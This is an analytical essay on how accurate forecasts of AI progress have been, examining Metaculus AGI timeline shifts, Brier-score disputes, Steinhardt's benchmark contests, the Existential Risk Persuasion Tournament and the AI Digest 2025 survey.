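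Over many questions, too much movement means a forecaster tends to drift back towards 50% after leaving it. She may be overreacting to each piece of news, or forgetting the base rate and her earlier evidence. Too little movement suggests that she underreacts or clings to her first impression. For example, going from 20% to 100% in one-point steps gives a total movement of 0.008, compared with 0.64 for a single jump. If she regularly updates in such small steps, her next one is easy to guess.

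The test can detect some faults that a calibration chart doesn't show. Augenblick and Rabin describe a person who forgets everything except the latest signal. She interprets each signal correctly, so her forecasts are well calibrated, but she keeps changing her mind and never becomes more certain. The test can also miss a forecaster who always drifts towards Yes, because she moves too much when she is below 50% and too little when she is above it, and the two errors can cancel.

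Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 593,218 forecasts by 3,408 people from the Good Judgment tournaments, and found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. The excess was a stable personal trait. Among people with an above-average number of forecasts, the correlation between their excess movement in the first and second halves of a year was 0.71. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair had an excess of only 4.6%, or 1.2% without very small trades.

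At first this seems to conflict with the finding by Atanasov and colleagues, in much the same data, that most people would have gained from larger updates. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) offer a way to reconcile the two in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*. They found, in a controlled experiment and in betting and financial markets, that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. A forecaster with both faults would update too much on minor headlines and too little on decisive news.

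The evidence from Metaculus is still too thin to show whether its crowd moves too much. In March 2023 an analyst ran the test on the community predictions for 5,335 questions, using the second half of each question's life. Average movement was 0.0238 and the average fall in uncertainty was 0.0191, so movement was about 25% higher. On the 199 questions about AI, it was about 52% higher. The analyst found no grounds to reject rational updating, but reached that conclusion by averaging the p-values of single questions, and a test on a single question can rarely reject rational updating. The set also mixed binary questions with questions about numbers and dates, for which Augenblick and Rabin show that no such limit on movement exists. An estimate that swings by decades may be reasonable if the range of possible answers is wide enough.

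### Yudkowsky's complaint about Metaculus

In April 2022 the Metaculus community prediction for the arrival of "weakly general AI", a single system able to pass a short list of tests, moved earlier, to 2033, as Alexander reported in *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022). Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for two decades that advanced AI could destroy humanity, responded the same day in a public Facebook post. He wrote that being a slightly better Bayesian (someone who revises probabilities by the laws of probability) means watching others "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions" that one had anticipated six years earlier. One's own beliefs could then follow a "random epistemic walk". He wondered whether Metaculus would do better if it forecast what its own forecast would be in three years.

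Metaculus had already tried something similar. In July 2020 it opened a question on what date its top forecasters would give, on 1 July 2022, for the first artificial general intelligence (Metaculus, 2020). The crowd's median was May 2035, with the middle half of its probability between May 2031 and October 2040. The top forecasters' date turned out to be June 2030, earlier than the crowd had predicted, as Yudkowsky would have expected. But even a calibrated forecaster should see half of all answers fall outside the middle half. The question also closed on 26 April 2022, more than two months before the date it asked about.

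Real news came out during those two months. In May the AI company DeepMind published Gato, a single model that could hold a conversation, caption images and play video games, and the Metaculus dates moved earlier again. In the comments under an essay by Jotto999 (2022), *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo sided with Yudkowsky. He argued that Gato only combined components that researchers had published over the previous few years, and that Metaculus should therefore have updated sooner.

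David Johnston said he moved his forecast on the question from 2034 to 2026 because Gato removed his main doubt, which was whether anyone would bother to combine language tasks and game playing in one system, even after it became possible. He saw Gato as evidence about researchers' interests more than about the power of AI, and thought nobody could have predicted those interests from earlier papers. Kokotajlo's argument is stronger for forecasters who had doubted the technology itself. Johnston's reasoning doesn't explain why the crowd's forecast was 2042 when his was 2034.

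Many of the people whose forecasts make up the crowd's median don't come back to revise them. According to one description of Metaculus's method, a question with 298 forecasters needs about 18 new forecasts before the median changes much. The median can therefore lag behind the news for a few days even if everyone who updates reacts correctly. New people also join when a subject is in the headlines, as they did that spring, so part of a shift in the median may come from a change in who is forecasting.

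Yudkowsky's position also has a problem, because a crowd moving towards a forecaster's view is weak evidence that the forecaster was right to hold it. Suppose the crowd correctly gives 90% to each of ten events, and a rival gives 99%. Nine of the events happen, and each time the crowd's forecast climbs towards the rival's, so the rival appears to have seen them coming. But the tenth event doesn't happen, and over all ten the rival's Brier score is 0.098, worse than the crowd's 0.090.

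### Why a median date can drift

The no-drift rule applies to the probability of a fixed event, such as "weakly general AI by the end of 2030", but not to the median date of an event that has yet to happen. People who make the complaint, and many who reply to it, treat a median date as if it were a probability.

Suppose an invention that hasn't yet arrived has a 10% chance of arriving each year, and everybody knows this. The chance that it still hasn't arrived is 53% after six years and 48% after seven, so the median arrival date is always a little under seven years away. In 2030 the correct median is late 2036, and if the invention hasn't arrived by 2031, it is late 2037. The median moves a year later each year until the invention arrives, even though nobody has made an error or learned anything new about the invention's prospects.

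The chance of a sudden arrival doesn't fully offset the median's slide. Over the next year, there is a 90% chance that the median moves one year later and a 10% chance that the invention appears, which moves the date about six years earlier. On average, the median moves about 0.3 years later. The mean date doesn't move on average. It is about nine and a half years away, so an arrival brings it forward by nine years, which, weighted by its 10% chance, exactly offsets the slide. The probability of an arrival within a fixed ten years also follows the rule. It starts at 65.1%, and after a year it has a 90% chance of being 61.3% and a 10% chance of being 100%, which averages 65.1%.

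A rational forecaster can therefore publish a median date that keeps moving later. This can't explain the crowd's forecasts in 2022, which were moving earlier. With no news, those dates should have moved later, so the crowd had either learned a good deal that year or been too cautious before.

### The Metaculus dates since 2022

Metaculus has two main questions about general AI, one for weakly general AI and one, with harder tests, for general AI. The early forecasts come from people who recorded them at the time, in *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* (2022), *What are the numbers in mind for the super-short AGI timelines* (2022), *The end of the world is getting nearer* (2022) and *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*. The 2025 forecasts come from a June copy of Metaculus's question about its top forecasters, and the latest ones come from the site's own list of questions.

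| Date of reading | Median for weakly general AI | Median for general AI |
|---|---|---|
| 19–20 April 2022 | 2033 | 2045 |
| July 2022 | – | June 2036 |
| September 2022 | – | July 2043 |
| 9 December 2022 | October 2027 | – |
| March 2023 | about mid-2025 | about 2033 |
| June 2025 | February 2027 | July 2033 |
| 26 July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

Nearly all the shortening happened within a year. The general date has barely moved since March 2023, so the event is now about three years closer. The weak date has stayed roughly two years away, much like the invention with a constant yearly chance. It was a little over two years away in March 2023, about 20 months away in June 2025 and 25 months away in July 2026.

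The weak question's median can slip from 2025 to 2028 without the earlier forecasts having been poor. If the crowd had always seen an even chance of the event happening within the next two years, it would have given about a one-in-three chance that the event would not happen by July 2026. The shift between the last two readings is harder to explain by the passage of time alone, because the median moved about 18 months later in 13 months. Some of that shift may reflect the question's requirement for a formal Turing test, which somebody has to organise, rather than doubts about AI.

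The median forecast on the general question swung widely in 2022, and a critic of Yudkowsky used this against him in the discussion of Jotto999's essay. Yudkowsky had suggested that his April post implicitly predicted another large shortening within three years. The critic answered that most Metaculus users would have predicted that too. The critic gave an 80% chance that the general median would shorten by five years at some point in the next three years, and an 85% chance that it would lengthen by five years at some point in that period. Both soon happened, as the median went from June 2036 to July 2043 in about two months, then back to March 2038.

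Such swings are unsurprising because the forecast was spread over many years. In April 2022 the crowd put a quarter of its probability between 2032 and the median of 2045, and another quarter between 2045 and 2067. That is about two percentage points per year before the median and one per year after it. Moving ten points of probability to earlier years was enough to make the median five years earlier, and moving six to later years was enough to make it five years later.

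The critic's argument works better against a claim that the date would move earlier at some point than against a claim about where it would end up. About three years after Yudkowsky's post, the general median was about twelve years earlier and the weak median about six, so he was right about the direction of both. But much the same news moves both dates, so predicting both directions correctly is not much harder than calling one coin toss.

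## The record of Metaculus on AI questions

Nobody can yet score the dates that Metaculus forecasters give for general AI, but by May 2023 the site had resolved 152 other questions about AI, on test scores, research papers, hardware, funding and laws. That spring, an outside analyst and Metaculus disagreed about whether the crowd's forecasts on such questions had been much better than chance.

### A first examination in 2021

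In July 2021, the forecaster Charles Dillon reviewed Metaculus's AI questions, using the community prediction from a quarter of the way through each question's life, before the answer could become obvious. Metaculus later said his work complemented its own.

Forty-one of the resolved binary questions asked whether some development in AI would happen by a deadline, usually a few months away. The crowd's probabilities implied that about 17.5 of the developments would happen, but only 11 did. Its Brier score was still 0.2027, close to the 0.2032 expected if its probabilities had been perfectly calibrated.

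This bias did not show in the score because a crowd that overstates every probability can still score almost exactly what it expected. If it says 80% and the events happen 70% of the time, it scores 0.22, which is worse than the 0.16 it should have expected. If it says 30% and the events happen 20% of the time, it scores 0.17, which is better than the 0.21 it should have expected. These differences can nearly cancel out in the average.

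Dillon put the chance that 11 or fewer of the developments would happen at 2.5% if the crowd's probabilities were right and the questions were independent. He didn't think they were independent, and he called the evidence of bias weak. Since 27% of the developments happened, someone who forecast 27% on every question would have scored 0.196, slightly better than the crowd, although nobody knew the 27% figure in advance.

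The crowd did worse on 16 questions with numerical answers. Progress was faster than expected on eight and slower on eight, so there was no sign of a general bias. But only two answers fell in the middle half of the crowd's forecast distribution, when about eight would have if the forecasts were well calibrated. The chance of two or fewer would then be about 0.2%, assuming the questions were independent. Some of the misses had little to do with AI research. For instance, cryptocurrency miners drove up the price of graphics cards, and performance on some tests didn't change, apparently because nobody had tried to improve it.

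Questions about dates were the hardest to judge. Seven of 41 had resolved, six of them earlier than forecast, but this sample favours early events because questions about events still to come can't have resolved. Dillon therefore checked all 41 and found five events that the crowd had thought at least 75% likely to have happened by then, of which two had happened. One question writer told Dillon he would soon resolve up to 40 overdue AI questions but still hadn't 18 months later, so the record depends partly on how promptly people resolve questions.

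### The score of 0.237

In March 2023 the analyst who tested how far Metaculus forecasts move also looked up the site's Brier scores by subject. Over the life of each question, the community prediction scored 0.126 on all subjects and 0.237 on AI. The analyst concluded that the crowd's AI forecasts were close to random, since always saying 50% gives 0.25. About 36.5% of the AI questions had resolved Yes, so saying 36.5% every time would have scored 0.232, slightly better than the crowd.

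The gap between the crowd's scores on AI and on other subjects is too large for base rates to explain. About 30% of the questions on Metaculus's main feed resolve Yes, so a constant forecast of 30% would score 0.21 on them. A constant forecast at the base rate for AI questions would score only 0.02 worse on those questions, whereas the crowd's scores differed by 0.11.

The Metaculus Prediction, a second way of combining forecasts, gave more weight to people with good records and extremised the result. It scored 0.168 on the same AI questions. The forecasters therefore knew a good deal that the ordinary median didn't reflect, and "close to random" described only the median.

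The analyst later broke the scores down by how long before resolution the forecast stood.

| Time before resolution | Number of AI questions | Community prediction, AI | Metaculus Prediction, AI | Community prediction, all subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At resolution | 46 | 0.198 | 0.128 | 0.092 |
| 1 month | 40 | 0.205 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| 6 months | 21 | 0.240 | 0.119 | 0.127 |
| 1 year | 13 | 0.254 | 0.107 | 0.145 |

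A year before resolution, the Metaculus community prediction on AI questions did no better than a constant forecast of 50%. Even at resolution, its score (lower is better) was more than twice as high on AI questions as on questions across all subjects.

The trend down the table is much weaker evidence than it looks. Each row covers a different set of questions, because a question that was open for three months has no forecast from a year before. The Metaculus Prediction apparently improved with distance, from 0.128 to 0.107, but differences between the sets of questions, or luck, are a more likely explanation than forecasters predicting AI better a year ahead than on the last day. With 13 questions, a single event that the crowd called 90% likely and that didn't happen adds 0.062 to the average, which is more than the whole rise of 0.056 in the community score from the first row to the last.

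### Metaculus's reply

Metaculus (2023) published its own analysis on 30 May, objecting that the figure of 0.237 came from a small subset of its AI questions. Its analysis included every question in any of four AI categories.

| Forecast | Brier score, 64 binary questions | CRPS, 88 continuous questions |
|---|---|---|
| Community prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
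| Always 50%, or a flat spread over the range | 0.25 | 0.172 |

The choice of categories made a large difference to the average score. If Metaculus's 64 questions included all 46 in the analyst's breakdown, and Metaculus and the analyst averaged scores in the same way, forecasts on the other 18 must have averaged about 0.13. Neither set is obviously the right one to use, because the categories range from benchmark results to companies' strategies.

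Metaculus then argued that 0.207 was a respectable score in itself, because a calibrated forecaster who gives a probability p has an expected score of p(1 − p), which is worse than 0.207 whenever p is between about 29% and 71%.

Metaculus ran a simulation to test how much luck could affect the crowd's score. It assumed that the crowd's average probability on each of the 64 questions was exactly right, so a question with an average of 60% had a 60% chance of resolving Yes. It drew outcomes for the full set of questions many times and scored the crowd against each set. Nearly a quarter of the simulated scores were worse than the real score of 0.207, which was therefore ordinary for a calibrated crowd. Metaculus concluded that nobody could call the crowd "near chance" when the data couldn't rule out perfect calibration.

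That conclusion doesn't follow, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster can still do no better than chance. Whether the crowd beat chance depends on how many of the 64 questions resolved Yes, which Metaculus didn't report. If 36.5% did, as in the analyst's set, the crowd's Brier score of 0.207 is about 11% better than the score from forecasting 36.5% on every question. If 27% did, as in Dillon's set, the crowd did worse than a constant forecast of 27%.

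Failing to reject calibration is also weak evidence for it when there are only 64 questions. If a crowd forecasts 70% on every question and the events happen 60% of the time, its expected Brier score is 0.6 × 0.09 + 0.4 × 0.49 = 0.25, no better than always forecasting 50%. Yet a simulation like Metaculus's would reject calibration only about half the time at the usual 5% threshold. Metaculus said that it wasn't claiming perfect calibration, but it mistakenly treated the failure to disprove calibration as an answer to a different criticism.

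The simulation had a subtler fault, which a comment in *Look at this calibration s-curve from calibration.city* explains for another dataset. Suppose a crowd gives a coin a 50% chance of heads before the toss and 100% after it lands heads. The crowd's average forecast is 75%, but every coin with that history came up heads. An average over time therefore shouldn't be calibrated, even if the forecast at each moment is. Metaculus's simulation would make a quarter of those coins land tails, so the simulated crowd would score worse than a real one with the same skill. The chance that a calibrated crowd scores above 0.207 is therefore somewhat lower than the simulation implies, by an amount that depends on how far the 64 forecasts moved.

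Metaculus also suspected that AI questions are harder than most. That is plausible, but the Metaculus Prediction scored 0.182 on the same 64 questions, so at least part of the crowd's error was avoidable.

### The case from continuous questions

Metaculus's community prediction beat an uninformed guess by more on numbers and dates than on binary questions. Its CRPS of 0.096 on numbers and dates was 44% lower than that of a flat guess, while its score on binary questions was 17% better than that of always forecasting 50%. When Metaculus resampled its 88 questions at random to see how much luck mattered, the community prediction lost its advantage over the flat guess in less than 0.1% of the samples.

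A flat guess can be easy to beat if question writers set ranges that are far too wide, because the answers then cluster in a small part of the range and anyone can see roughly where. That doesn't seem to have happened here. The flat guess had an average CRPS of 0.172 on these questions, close to the 0.167 it would get if the answers were scattered evenly over the range. A forecast that extended recent trends might have been harder to beat, but Metaculus didn't test one.

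The crowd was still overconfident. In the comments under the analysis, Metaculus's Peter Mühlbacher said that the worst continuous forecasts about AI were overconfident and that extremising made them worse. Dillon likewise found that 14 of 16 numerical outcomes fell outside the middle half of the forecast. CRPS penalises such errors mildly. On Metaculus's version of the log score (higher is better), the community prediction scored 0.969 and the Metaculus Prediction 0.842, so the adjustments that had helped on binary questions reduced accuracy on continuous ones.

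Metaculus was judging its own product, as a reader pointed out when asking for the data and code. Mühlbacher directed the reader to the site's public data feed and offered to send the code, which he described as a messy part of a larger project. The conflict of interest is real, but the unfavorable figure of 0.237 also came from Metaculus's own public track-record page. That page could mislead readers because in 2023 it showed scores at resolution by default, when the answer is often nearly known. Readers had to select "all times" to see the less favorable average.

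### Questions that share a cause

The simulation had each question resolve independently of the others, but the outcomes of real questions about AI are related. A breakthrough in training methods can raise scores on a dozen tests in the same month, and a shortage of chips can hold back several projects at once.

Even a weak correlation between the scores on different questions can greatly reduce how much information they provide. If the scores on any two questions had a correlation of 0.1, 64 questions would contain about as much information as nine independent ones. With a correlation of 0.02, they would contain about as much as 28. Nobody has published an estimate of the correlation for these questions, and it may be low, because a law on AI and a count of research papers have little in common.

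Dependence weakens the case on both sides of the dispute. It widens the range of scores that a calibrated crowd might get by luck, so 0.207 becomes even weaker evidence of miscalibration. But it also widens the range for a crowd with no insight, which weakens Metaculus's claim that its forecasts "robustly outperform naïve baselines". The claim is less vulnerable for the continuous results, which have a larger margin over the baseline than the binary ones.

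### Too slow on benchmarks, too fast elsewhere

A reader cannot tell from 0.237 or 0.207 in which direction to correct a forecast. A tournament on AI progress that the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019 is more useful for this. In July 2023, Javier Prieto's *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* examined the 69 of its 111 questions that had resolved clearly, checking where each answer fell within the Metaculus Prediction's range when the question closed.

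Prieto found no overall bias across the 69 questions, because opposite errors cancelled out. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare AI models, and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. He doubted that the questions on computing power and papers were very informative about AI, because one computing measure mainly tracks supercomputers that run scientific simulations, and temporary jumps in the price of graphics cards caused the biggest misses. He was about 80% confident that forecasters on Metaculus had really underestimated benchmark progress up to then, but thought they had probably begun to adjust.

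Dillon's binary questions were also mostly about benchmarks, and on them the crowd expected too much progress. The two studies covered different questions and different years, and Dillon's evidence was weak. Still, anyone who used his result in 2021 to lower later forecasts of benchmark progress would probably have made them less accurate.

Prieto also concluded that Metaculus "narrowly beats chance". On a log score where a flat guess earns 0, the average was 0.70 for the tournament and 2.17 for all of the site's continuous questions. With base-2 logarithms, the tournament forecasts typically assigned the right answer about 1.6 times the probability density that a flat guess would, compared with about 4.5 times for forecasts across the whole site. About 70% of the tournament forecasts beat the flat guess.

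Mühlbacher replied that 70% isn't as poor as it sounds. Someone who knows the exact odds for the sum of two dice will beat a guess that gives all 11 totals equal odds only two thirds of the time, because totals such as 2 and 12 are less likely than 1 in 11. He also thought it unfair to compare scores at closing time, since many tournament questions closed more than a year before they resolved and most Metaculus questions don't. Prieto agreed that this was an important caveat. But within the tournament, forecasts made further ahead scored no worse, which suggests that the long wait explains only part of the gap.

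### Since 2023

Most of the tournament questions came due before or very soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so the published record largely misses the years in which AI changed fastest. Metaculus last edited its analysis in March 2024, and there appears to be no later study of how its crowd has done on AI questions. Readers can only filter the track-record page by subject and judge the scores themselves. Recent work, such as *AI forecasting in 2026*, covers how well AI systems forecast rather than the accuracy of forecasts about AI.

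No calibration curve seems to have been published for AI contracts on the real-money markets Kalshi and Polymarket either, although *Prediction Arena* (2026) describes Kalshi contracts on AI model rankings and industry events. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026), the largest study of the two exchanges, covers 353 million trades and sorts Kalshi's contracts into sports, politics, crypto, finance, weather and entertainment. On Polymarket, technology launches fall under "Other", along with celebrity events and memes.

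Results from other subjects are a poor substitute for results on AI, because Le found large differences between subjects. Adjusted for past results, a Kalshi price of 75 cents corresponded to a probability of about 89% in politics but only 69% in weather. Prices more than a month before resolution were usually too close to 50%. That may well be true of AI contracts too, but nobody has shown it.

*Empirical Calibration of Polymarket* reports a Brier score of 0.025 for 7,661 markets on all subjects, using data from April 2026. The score is this low mostly because the questions were easy and the prices were taken late in each market. Of the 29 markets priced around 70%, 96.5% resolved Yes, but that is a small sample.

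Manifold is the only market with a published breakdown for AI. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?*, from 2026, covers 4,215 resolved AI markets, 31.8% of which resolved Yes. It uses a skill score that is 0 for a forecaster who always gives the base rate and 1 for a perfect one.

| Markets | Skill 3 days after opening | Skill halfway | Skill 3 days before resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
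| AI in general | 0.165 | 0.312 | 0.637 |
| OpenAI | 0.230 | 0.402 | 0.683 |
| Technical AI timelines | 0.156 | 0.295 | 0.631 |
| AI safety | 0.109 | 0.275 | 0.656 |
| US politics | 0.253 | 0.382 | 0.671 |

By these figures, AI is an ordinary topic on Manifold, ranking 42nd of 100 for early skill, just below sport in general, whereas on Metaculus in 2023 it had been far worse than average. The Brier score of 0.207 on Metaculus would be equivalent to a skill of about 0.11 if 36.5% of those questions resolved Yes. The questions on the two platforms differ, though, and Manifold's users can create markets about almost anything.

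The analysis gives no separate calibration curve for AI. Across all subjects, prices were about 8 percentage points too high three days after a market opened and 1 point too high three days before it resolved. The 6,082 markets tagged as New Year's resolutions, few of which succeeded, probably account for a good part of the overpricing.

A reader then pointed out that the analysis dropped markets that lasted less than a week or attracted fewer than three traders, even though nobody can identify those markets when they are new. Its author tried to fix this but found that Manifold overwrites a market's planned closing date when the market resolves early, and said the post would return to draft.

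## How experts, superforecasters and survey respondents have scored on AI progress

Forecasting platforms have published little about their accuracy on AI since 2023, but the organisers of several tournaments and surveys have published more. These organisers know who answered, so they can compare AI researchers with superforecasters, and both groups with simple rules of thumb.

### Steinhardt's benchmark contests, 2021 to 2023

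In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best AI scores on four benchmarks at the end of June in each of the next four years. MATH consists of problems from mathematics contests, and MMLU consists of multiple-choice exams from secondary school to postgraduate level. The third benchmark tested whether AI could classify short videos, and the fourth tested whether it could classify images altered to fool it. The forecasters used Hypermind, a platform that pays for accuracy, and each question had a prize pool of $5,000.

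Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting One Year In* (2022) reports the first results. The crowd had expected the best MATH score to rise from 6.9% to 12.7%, but it reached 50.3%. On MMLU, the crowd expected 57.1%, but the best score was about 68%. Both scores were far out in the tails of the crowd's forecasts. AI also improved somewhat faster than expected on videos, but more slowly on altered images.

The size of the MATH miss depended on the timing of one announcement. The record of 50.3% came from Minerva, a model Google announced on the day the forecasts came due. The previous record was about 7%, so if Google had waited another day, the crowd's 12.7% would have been too high. The forecast was still poor, because the crowd gave almost no probability to a jump of this kind, but a result on one benchmark on one date is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill.

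Hypermind also limited how widely forecasters could spread their probability. Eli Lifland, who took part, thought there was a 40% chance that his 90% interval would have included the MMLU result without this limit, but he was about 90% sure that the MATH result would still have been above his 95th percentile. Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, had no such limit when Steinhardt paid them about $2,500 to forecast MATH scores in 2026. They gave only about a 25% chance to a score above 50% by then, and Minerva reached that score four years early.

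Steinhardt suspected, based only on conversations, that the typical machine-learning researcher would have done even worse. In July 2022 he published his own probability distributions for the June 2023 results. He reported in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) that the MATH result of 69.6% fell at his 41st percentile and the MMLU result at his 66th. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters again missed badly on MMLU, even though their forecasts closed a month after he published his.

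Steinhardt's score on MATH also depended on the contest's rules, which excluded a technique because of the data its developers had used for training. The technique was part of the research behind the record and added about 10 points. If it had counted, he would probably have underestimated progress on both benchmarks instead of one.

He also checked whether he had been right for the right reasons, which few forecasters do in public. He had listed possible sources of improvement on MATH, and most contributed. But he had forgotten that developers would train models on more data as well as making them larger.

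Steinhardt ranked the Metaculus crowd and himself first, followed by the AI experts in a 2022 tournament, the superforecasters in the same tournament, and Hypermind. He noted that his own result rested on only two benchmarks. The tournament's participants had forecast scores for 2024, which were not yet known, so he compared their forecasts with what Metaculus then expected for that year. Experts who wrote down probability distributions, with some money at stake, did much better than he had expected from hallway chats with colleagues. He attributed this partly to effort and partly to the possibility that experts who register a forecast are more likely to be right.

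### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran that tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Participants worked through four stages and could earn rewards for accurate forecasts and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. They stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

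By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The institute summarised the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome on each of four measures of AI progress. QuALITY is a test of reading comprehension on long texts.

| Observed result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
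|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts typically gave the actual outcomes 2.8 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. That makes a large difference to the log score but a small one to the Brier score. On the Olympiad question, the experts' Brier score was 0.84 and the superforecasters' was 0.95.

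If each figure is the probability given to at least as much progress as there was, a calibrated forecaster's figures would average 50% over many questions, so the average of 24.6% should be compared with 50% rather than 100%. On four independent questions, a calibrated forecaster would average 24.6% or less about one time in 25, and 9.7% or less about one time in a thousand. But the four measures weren't independent. Better language models raised all of them, so one unforeseen advance could account for most of the surprise.

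The superforecasters had also missed some news. Early on, they gave only a 5% chance to a MATH score above 55% in 2024, although Minerva had just reached 50%. Steinhardt thought they might have run out of time, and they raised their forecasts in the later stages. One participant commented on Steinhardt's post that he had skipped the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's result for months before its release, so the tournament went without what may have been its best-informed forecast.

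Across all subjects, the experts were no more accurate than the superforecasters, partly because they did worse on climate technology. The most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Their better results on AI may therefore reflect general optimism about their own subject as well as knowledge of it.

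Both groups beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant. But individual participants failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The group's median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, which gave it a probable lead over the no-change algorithm but not over trend extrapolation.

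The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that move slowly, and simple rules do well on both. The comparison pools all 38 questions, so it doesn't show whether extending trends would have beaten the participants on AI, though a no-change rule would have done very badly on the MATH benchmark.

*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the institute's announcement of the full report, describes the overall result as "performance parity" between superforecasters and experts. That is fair for the 38 questions as a whole, but only a few were about AI, and the experts did clearly better on the four in the table. The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030.

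### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked its readers to forecast AI progress through the end of 2025. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025), the survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and drew 421 people, mostly through social media, a mailing list and the organisers' contacts. Every question was optional. The research group Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Lifland.

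| Measure | Value given to respondents | Median forecast | Result | Share of 80% intervals that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
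| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 57.7% |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

Epoch AI concluded that the respondents were mostly right about benchmarks. That is true of RE-Bench and FrontierMath, and respondents overestimated the SWE-bench Verified score by 7 points. It is less clear for OSWorld, where Epoch AI called the forecast fairly close when it believed the result was 66.3%. It later corrected the result to 72.6%, so the forecast was off by almost 13 points.

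The near-perfect forecast on FrontierMath was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which it said scored about 24%, when the previous best was 2%. The median forecast was about 30 points too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10 points too high among those who answered afterwards. The 40% in the table combines the two groups. If OpenAI had announced o3 a month later, much the same people would have produced a large underestimate.

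The figures that the organisers supplied also contributed to the two largest misses. The revenue figure of $4.7 billion relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024, and by the end of the year the three companies were probably at about $6.4 billion. If respondents had applied the same growth to the later figure, their median would have been about $22 billion instead of $16 billion, closing about 40% of the gap with the actual result. The rest of the error came from not foreseeing that revenue would grow almost fivefold in a year. On Cybench, the organisers gave 35% as the best score because they didn't know that the US government's AI Safety Institute had already measured 45%.

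Respondents gave other reasons for their low forecasts on Cybench. Some expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores, since a model that is good at hacking would attract scrutiny. Others cited the difficulty of the tasks and did not extrapolate from the trend in scores.

About a third of respondents also gave 80% intervals. Across the seven measures, about 77% of these intervals contained the result, very close to the 80% target. This is better than usual, since people tend to give intervals that are too narrow. But the 900 intervals covered only seven outcomes, which makes them much weaker evidence than if each had covered a different outcome. If revenue had grown threefold, for example, coverage would have changed for more than 100 people at once. The respondents who gave intervals may also have been more careful than the rest.

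OpenAI rated the danger of its models in four areas, and the survey also asked how likely each rating was to rise by the end of 2025. The median respondent gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. All three questions resolved Yes, so the medians had an average Brier score of 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%.

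That score depends on the question about chemical, biological and nuclear threats. Without that question, the average would be 0.141. In the spring of 2025, after OpenAI had changed its rating system, the organisers said they wouldn't be able to resolve the question, but they later resolved it as Yes. They left the question about the fourth area, persuasion, unresolved because OpenAI had stopped rating that area.

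### Does everyone underestimate AI?

In 2023, Hypermind's forecasters underestimated AI progress on the MMLU benchmark, but the Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt were close on both MMLU and MATH, and Steinhardt slightly overestimated progress on MATH. These results contradict the common claim that experts always underestimate AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, makes a typical version of that claim when it says AI has "consistently surprised experts for over a decade". It cites Steinhardt's contests and adds that forecasters underestimated progress again in 2023.

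The AI Digest survey fits the claim even less well. On its five benchmarks, respondents were about right on two, too low on two and too high on one. Their revenue forecast was far too low, and their forecast for public concern was more than three times the actual figure. Raising every forecast by a margin, as the 2022 results might have suggested, would have improved the forecasts for Cybench and revenue but worsened those for SWE-bench Verified and public concern.

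Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she had overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, which she forecast a week before o3. She had also underestimated revenue, forecasting only about $17 billion. She felt that in previous years she had made the opposite, more usual mistakes, underestimating test scores and overestimating practical usefulness, though she had registered no clear predictions then.

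The survey doesn't reliably show what people in general believe, however, because its respondents are less likely than most to underestimate AI. Half of them expected machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would have extremely bad results. A broader group might therefore have guessed too low on every question, and even these respondents predicted only half of the actual revenue.

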